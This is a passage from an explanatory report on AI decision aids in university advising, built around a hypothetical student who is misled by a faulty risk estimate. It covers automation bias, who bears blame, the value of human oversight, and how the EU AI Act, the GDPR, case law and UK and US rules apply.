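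In emergency medicine, the skill at risk is thinking of possible diagnoses, especially dangerous ones, before anyone supplies a list. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* reports that structured help from a language model can improve trainees' immediate diagnoses, but that its convenience may lead them to trust the model too much and think of fewer diagnoses themselves. Much of the literature behind this worry consists of opinion pieces and surveys.

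People who run power grids, railways and air traffic face a similar problem, and a mistake there can spread through the network quickly. Hamouche, Dettling and colleagues (2026), in *A Methodical Approach to AI-Supported Human Learning in Complex Task Environments*, argue that AI which only recommends solutions teaches operators little, just as students don't learn mathematics from a teacher who tells them the answers. They propose four other kinds of support:

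| Support | Example for a network operator |
|---|---|
| Transparency | The AI shows how current disruptions are connected |
| Exploration | The operator changes a simulated network and sees what happens |
| Animation (prompting reflection) | The AI asks, "Which network indicators led you to expect this outcome?" |
| Mirroring | The AI shows whether the operator's predictions tend to be too optimistic |

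The proposal is conceptual, and the team has not yet evaluated it. Exploration seems especially useful for trainees because they can follow a bad decision to its end in a simulation. On a live network, a supervisor's veto would stop the decision before they saw where it led.

### What transfers to education

Lena is most like the patient, so decision aids are the most useful model for her assistant, particularly their questions about preferences. Before showing her any figures, the assistant could ask how much a delayed degree would matter to her and how many hours she could give to tutoring. An adviser could then go through her answers and the evidence with her, as the surgeons did in Texas.

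The clinical trials transfer less directly because they depend on a right answer. Researchers could plant a wrong diagnosis in a case because they knew the correct one. The same method works for a statistics problem or a missed prerequisite, but not for Lena's decision to postpone. Under-reliance also means something different for her. A doctor who ignores sound advice may breach a duty to a patient, whereas Lena may ignore a good estimate because she would rather take the risk.

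Some decisions get feedback much sooner than others. A network operator may see the effect of a decision within minutes, and the Kenyan researchers could look for treatment failures after two weeks. Lena may not know for two years whether postponing was wise, and even then she won't know how the other choice would have turned out. Comparing predictions with results, as Hamouche and colleagues suggest, would work well for her weekly study plans. She would learn to choose courses faster from past students' cases with known outcomes.

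Time pressure is easier to remove in education than in emergency medicine. A doctor can't postpone a decision about a patient who is bleeding, but a university sets its own registration deadlines. If students have no time to review the evidence before a deadline, the university can show it to them a week earlier.

The case for a veto depends mainly on whether a mistake could harm other people. A student teacher planning a lesson for 30 children, or a nursing student preparing a dose, needs a supervisor who can stop a mistake. Lena's choice about statistics mostly affects her, so her adviser can question it or argue against it but doesn't need the power to block it.

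## Who is responsible, and what the law requires

Suppose Lena's assistant put her risk of failing at 56% when the correct figure was 39%. She postponed statistics, which delayed two later courses, and she will graduate a year late. The error occurred because a software update stopped the assistant from reading attendance records. The supplier hadn't tested the update on the university's data, and the university installed it without checking it. Lena's adviser saw the same 56% in a ten-minute meeting and agreed with her plan, and Lena then pressed "accept".

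| | What they controlled | Could they have found the error? |
|---|---|---|
| Lena | Her choice among the options | Only if she knew that attendance should count |
| The adviser | His advice | Perhaps, by asking which facts the figure included |
| The university | The choice of system, the data and the checks after updates | Yes, by rerunning a few old cases |
| The supplier | The software and the update | Yes, by testing it on the university's data |

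On these facts, the university and the supplier should bear most of the responsibility, because they could have found the error easily and Lena could not. If the screen had shown a warning that attendance data were missing, she and her adviser would have had a reason to ask for a new estimate. If the estimate had been sound and she had simply regretted the delay later, nobody would have been at fault.

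### How the nearest person gets the blame

The registration log shows only that Lena accepted the plan. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, blame tends to fall on the nearest person, even one who had little control over it. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, this person absorbs the blame and protects the system and the organisations behind it.

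One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel showed only whether the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators thought the valve was closed and cut back the emergency cooling. They made a serious mistake, but the panel had misled them, much as the 56% misled Lena.

Elish's argument points to a risk in the designs this report has described. The button that protects Lena's authority also creates a record of her consent, which the university could use to defend itself. A rule that an adviser must review every plan could likewise make him answerable for hundreds of estimates he cannot check.

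A few accident histories can't show how often blame falls this way, and people at the controls can still be at fault. An adviser who had the time, training and data to check a strange estimate, and didn't, would deserve some of the blame. The argument best supports matching each person's responsibility to what they could know and change.

### Whether human oversight protects anyone

Ben Green makes a broader criticism in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to oversee algorithms as the policies expect. He also concluded that the policies give faulty tools false legitimacy, because officials and suppliers can point to the person who is supposed to catch the errors.

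Green would put the burden of proof on the organisation. Before adopting an algorithm, a government agency would have to justify using one and show evidence that its planned oversight works. The public could then review the case before the agency went ahead.

The experiments with planted errors support much of Green's first point, since even very experienced radiologists often made mistakes when the AI did. But people's performance also varied with the design, so a university may be able to find a form of oversight that works, and a similar test could provide the evidence Green wants. Removing the adviser could also leave Lena worse off. Even if the adviser can't detect a faulty estimate, he may learn that she was ill last term or needs statistics for a summer job.

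Viberg, Cukurova and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting and Promoting Human Agency in Education*, report on a workshop that considered four conditions for meaningful human control, proposed by Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues. They can be applied to Lena's assistant as follows:

| Condition | What it could mean for Lena |
|---|---|
| The AI has clear limits in morally sensitive areas | It may estimate risks and draft plans, but not refuse her a course |
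| People and the AI understand the task in compatible ways | It doesn't treat avoiding a fail as the whole goal when she also cares about graduating on time |
| People's responsibility matches their actual ability to control the system | Her adviser answers for his advice, but not for a data fault he couldn't see |
| Clear links connect the AI's actions to human decisions | A named person approved the update and the choice of comparison group |

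The third condition directly addresses Elish's concern, because it rules out holding people responsible for what they can't control. The four conditions don't fully address Green's, since a university could formally meet them while its advisers still missed most errors. The workshop's participants called oversight necessary but insufficient. They also warned that oversight can require extensive data collection, and that pressure to save money may lead institutions to automate fully.

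### A learner's choice and an institution's decision

The law mainly covers decisions that organisations make about people. If Lena reads her estimate and postpones the course, she has made the decision herself. European law gives her far more rights if the department reads the same estimate and refuses to waive a prerequisite, because the institution has then made a decision about her.

That distinction is reasonable, but it leaves a gap. In the earlier flagging example, a university got 60% of students to postpone without making a formal decision for any of them. A student steered by a system may therefore have less protection than one refused by a department, even though both lose a year.

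### Which educational uses the EU AI Act covers

Most of the duties in the EU's AI Act concern "high-risk" systems, which organisations may use if they meet certain requirements. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system or has it developed, from the deployer, which uses it. Here the supplier is the provider and the university is the deployer.

The Act's Annex III lists four high-risk uses in education: deciding on access, admission or assignment; evaluating learning outcomes; assessing what level of education someone should receive; and monitoring students for cheating in tests. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret these uses, and the European Commission's *Education and vocational training* page gives examples. Applied to cases like Lena's, they suggest the following:

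| Use | Likely classification |
|---|---|
| A tutor adjusts the difficulty of practice problems | Not high-risk |
| A student's own app suggests courses based on interests she enters | Not high-risk |
| A university's assistant shows Lena an estimate from her records, and she decides | Unclear |
| A department uses that estimate to decide whether she may take a course | High-risk |
| A placement tool tells teachers whether a student belongs in a beginner or advanced class | High-risk |
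| Software proposes marks that count towards a final grade | High-risk |

The example in the draft closest to Lena's assistant is a system that recommends courses to students. That system falls outside the high-risk category because students supply the information themselves and the institution doesn't use the system. Lena's university runs her assistant and gives it her records, so the example doesn't settle her case. The argument for excluding her assistant is good if only she acts on its output, but much weaker if the department also uses it.

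The treatment of tutors is also open to dispute. The Act's wording, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers evaluating learning outcomes "including when those outcomes are used to steer the learning process". The draft guidelines limit this to evaluations that contribute to a final decision about a student's education or career, which leaves out most adaptive tutors. Viberg and colleagues read the Act much more broadly in their 2025 editorial, describing it as covering most AI learning tools. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that the guidelines aren't binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reported that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

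### Exceptions for minor and preparatory tasks

A system with a listed use can fall outside the high-risk category if it performs only a narrow procedural task, improves work a person has already completed, detects patterns in past decisions, or prepares for an assessment. Sorting applications by the level of study applied for is a narrow procedural task. According to the European Commission's draft, labelling documents "useful" or "less useful" does not qualify as one because it involves a judgement that could affect the decision.

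The draft applies a similar test to evidence. General information, such as a reference to the relevant rules, can count as preparation, but a specific recommendation or an evaluation of the individual case can't. A display that reminds the department of its prerequisite policy might therefore qualify, while one that puts Lena's risk at 39% would not.

Her estimate would also fail because none of the exceptions applies to profiling, which means automatically processing personal data to evaluate someone, for instance by predicting their performance. So if Lena's assistant falls within a listed use, it is high-risk even if it never makes a recommendation.

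The draft treats human oversight as a duty that comes with high-risk status, and says a provider can't avoid that status just by requiring human involvement. A provider also can't avoid it by splitting one product into an evidence tool and a decision tool, because the draft assesses connected parts together if their joint output materially influences a decision.

### Oversight and the university's duties

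Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. Awareness may not be enough, since training in AI didn't fully protect the doctors in Pakistan from this bias.

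Article 26 covers deployers. For a high-risk system, Lena's university would have to follow the supplier's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It would have to monitor the system, report serious problems and make sure that any data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative. It would also have to keep automatic logs for at least six months, and tell students when it uses the system to make or help make decisions about them. Article 27 also requires public bodies and private providers of public services to assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it.

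A university can take on the provider's heavier duties by turning a general chatbot into an admissions tool. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, then requires the original supplier to provide technical documentation, information about known failures and access for testing. The supplier is exempt if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system, so a university should check the terms before it starts.

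### When these duties apply

High-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. For the educational uses in Annex III, the position is now:

| Rule or system | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Classification, human oversight and deployers' duties (including Articles 14, 26 and 27) | From 2 December 2027 |
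| High-risk systems already on the market by then | Only after a significant change in design |
| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030, even without a design change |

Lena's university therefore has no duties under Article 14 or 26 yet in December 2026. Whether it would count as a public authority for the 2030 deadline may depend on the country and how the university is set up. The amendments do not change the wording of either article.

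It is unclear whether students can already rely on the right to an explanation in Article 86. It is in a different chapter, which the amendments don't postpone, so by its wording it has applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them don't apply until December 2027. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* doesn't list it among the rules enforced since August.

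### When a score counts as a decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies, and its Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply where the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. All three require safeguards, which for contracts and consent include the right to human intervention, to give one's own view and to contest the decision. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22, so a university should check the current text.

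A university may still fall under Article 22 if its software supplies only a score and a person makes the decision. In the SCHUFA case (C-634/21), decided in December 2023, a lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave her a poor score. The agency argued that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions. The Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the lender might not be able to explain the score, and the agency could say it had decided nothing.

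Claiming that the system only supplies evidence is therefore not a reliable legal defence. If a department nearly always refuses students whose estimated risk is above 50%, the estimate may count as the decision, even though a member of staff signs each refusal. The department could reply that it reached the same result from the underlying marks. To test that, the university could hide the estimate from a random half of the reviewers and compare the two groups' refusals.

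The judgment doesn't clearly extend to Lena's own choice. In SCHUFA, another organisation acted on the score, whereas Lena uses her estimate herself and can ignore it. Article 22 probably doesn't apply to her choice, but other parts of the GDPR do. The university must process her data fairly, and she can ask to see it and have errors corrected.

### What an explanation must contain

When Article 22 applies, people can also ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. The Court clarified this right in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22) in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to a clear explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach her result. A complex formula would not be enough, but showing how different personal data would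 have changed the result could be.

For Lena, such an explanation might read: "With your attendance included, your estimated risk would have been 39% instead of 56%." This would have exposed the error at once. A supplier can't refuse to provide one simply by citing trade secrets, because it must give the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the competing interests.

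Article 86 of the AI Act covers some decisions that a person makes with AI. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, someone affected by a decision based on a high-risk system's output can ask the deployer to explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must also have made the decision, so this right would cover a refusal by the department but not her own choice to postpone.

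The Article 86 right to an explanation applies only where EU law doesn't already provide one. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, concludes that it matters only where the GDPR gives no such right. Its main use may therefore be in decisions where a person was too involved for Article 22 of the GDPR to apply. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. Telling someone only that the AI "supported" a refusal would hardly do that.

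### Compensation for a lost year

None of these rights restores the year Lena lost. The EU's new product liability rules cover software sold from 9 December 2026, but they compensate for injury, damaged property and lost data, not for a delayed career. The GDPR allows compensation for harm caused by a breach of its rules, but Lena would have to show that the wrong estimate was a breach and that she would have taken statistics if she had seen 39%.

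Ordinary law on careless statements may offer another route. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered an airline to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about refunds for bereavement fares. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website and found that it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The case was small and doesn't bind courts elsewhere. A refund rule is also easier to check than a risk estimate, so a false statement about prerequisites would be closer to the airline's error than the 56% estimate was.

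### Rules in the UK and the US

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened the UK's version of Article 22 from February 2026. Organisations may now make most significant decisions automatically if they inform the person, let them comment on and contest the decision, and offer human intervention. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. A decision counts as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved, so a quick signature doesn't avoid the rules. The SCHUFA judgment doesn't bind UK courts, though they may take it into account.

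The US has both federal and state rules. Under the federal student privacy law, FERPA, Lena could inspect her education records and ask the university to correct inaccurate ones, but she would have no general right to an explanation of an algorithm. Civil rights laws prohibit discrimination whether or not the university used AI. In 2024, Colorado passed a law covering AI in important educational decisions, but in 2025 it postponed the law's start date to 30 June 2026 while legislators debated changes. A university there needs to check which version is in force.

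California has a more precise test of human involvement. From 1 January 2027, its privacy rules on automated decisions will apply to businesses that use technology to replace human judgement in decisions such as educational admissions. A review counts as human involvement only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the output, considers it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. The rules generally don't cover public or non-profit universities, but institutions outside the rules could adopt the test voluntarily.

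### Added duties when learners are children

Children may not understand how a system uses their data, and they often can't refuse a tool that their school has chosen. The GDPR requires explanations that a child can understand, and its preamble says that significant automated decisions should not concern children. When an online service relies on a child's consent, a parent must give or authorise it if the child is under 16. National law may lower that age, but not below 13. The AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to consider harm to people under 18.

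The EU AI Act already bans AI that infers the emotions of students of any age in education, except for medical or safety reasons. An AI tutor therefore can't read frustration from a student's face to decide when to help. In the US, parents hold FERPA rights until their child turns 18 or enters college. Online services there need parental consent to collect personal data from children under 13, though schools can sometimes consent on the parents' behalf.

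A parent's consent doesn't settle who should decide, so a 15-year-old choosing school subjects should still see the evidence and give her own view. A teacher should check that she understands the evidence. The school should also make sure that an early prediction about her isn't still being used years after it has stopped being accurate.

### A division of duties and the records to keep

A university shouldn't wait until 2027 to settle who does what. For Lena's assistant, a fair division would be:

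| Who | Duties |
|---|---|
| Supplier | Test every update, disclose known failures, keep old versions available for investigations |
| University | Choose the comparison group, check updates on old cases, give advisers enough time, correct errors and offer remedies |
| Adviser | Ask about Lena's goals, question estimates that don't fit what he knows, report suspected faults |
| Lena | Correct facts about her own life where she can, consider clear warnings, make the choice |

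The university also needs records that would let an independent reviewer reconstruct what happened:

| Record | What it would show in Lena's case |
|---|---|
| Evidence shown, with its wording and order | She saw 56%, with no warning about missing data |
| Evidence withheld or unavailable, and the reason | The assistant had stopped reading her attendance |
| Model version, data date and comparison group | The estimate came from the updated version |
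| Any recommendation or proposal | Whether the assistant went beyond evidence |
| Her response, and her reasons if she chose to give them | She postponed because the risk was above 50% |
| What the adviser saw and did | He saw only the final figure |
| The appeal route, her complaint and the outcome | Who reviewed the case, and what they changed |

With these records, the reviewer could run Lena's case through the old and new versions, get 39% and 56%, and trace the error to the update. If the log contained only her click, the error would appear to be Lena's.

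The six-month minimum for logs in Article 26 is too short for this purpose, because a student may not discover that a decision harmed her until she is close to graduating. The university could keep a short decision record until a year after she leaves and delete the full conversation much sooner. Lena should be able to read her record, and the university shouldn't use her stated reasons to judge her.

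The screen that shows the estimate should also explain how to appeal. The appeal should go to someone who didn't choose the system or advise Lena, and who can see the records and has the power to provide a remedy. Lena shouldn't have to prove how the software failed, because the university and the supplier hold that information. If the reviewer confirms the error early enough, the university could offer her a free place on a summer statistics course and let her start epidemiology on time.
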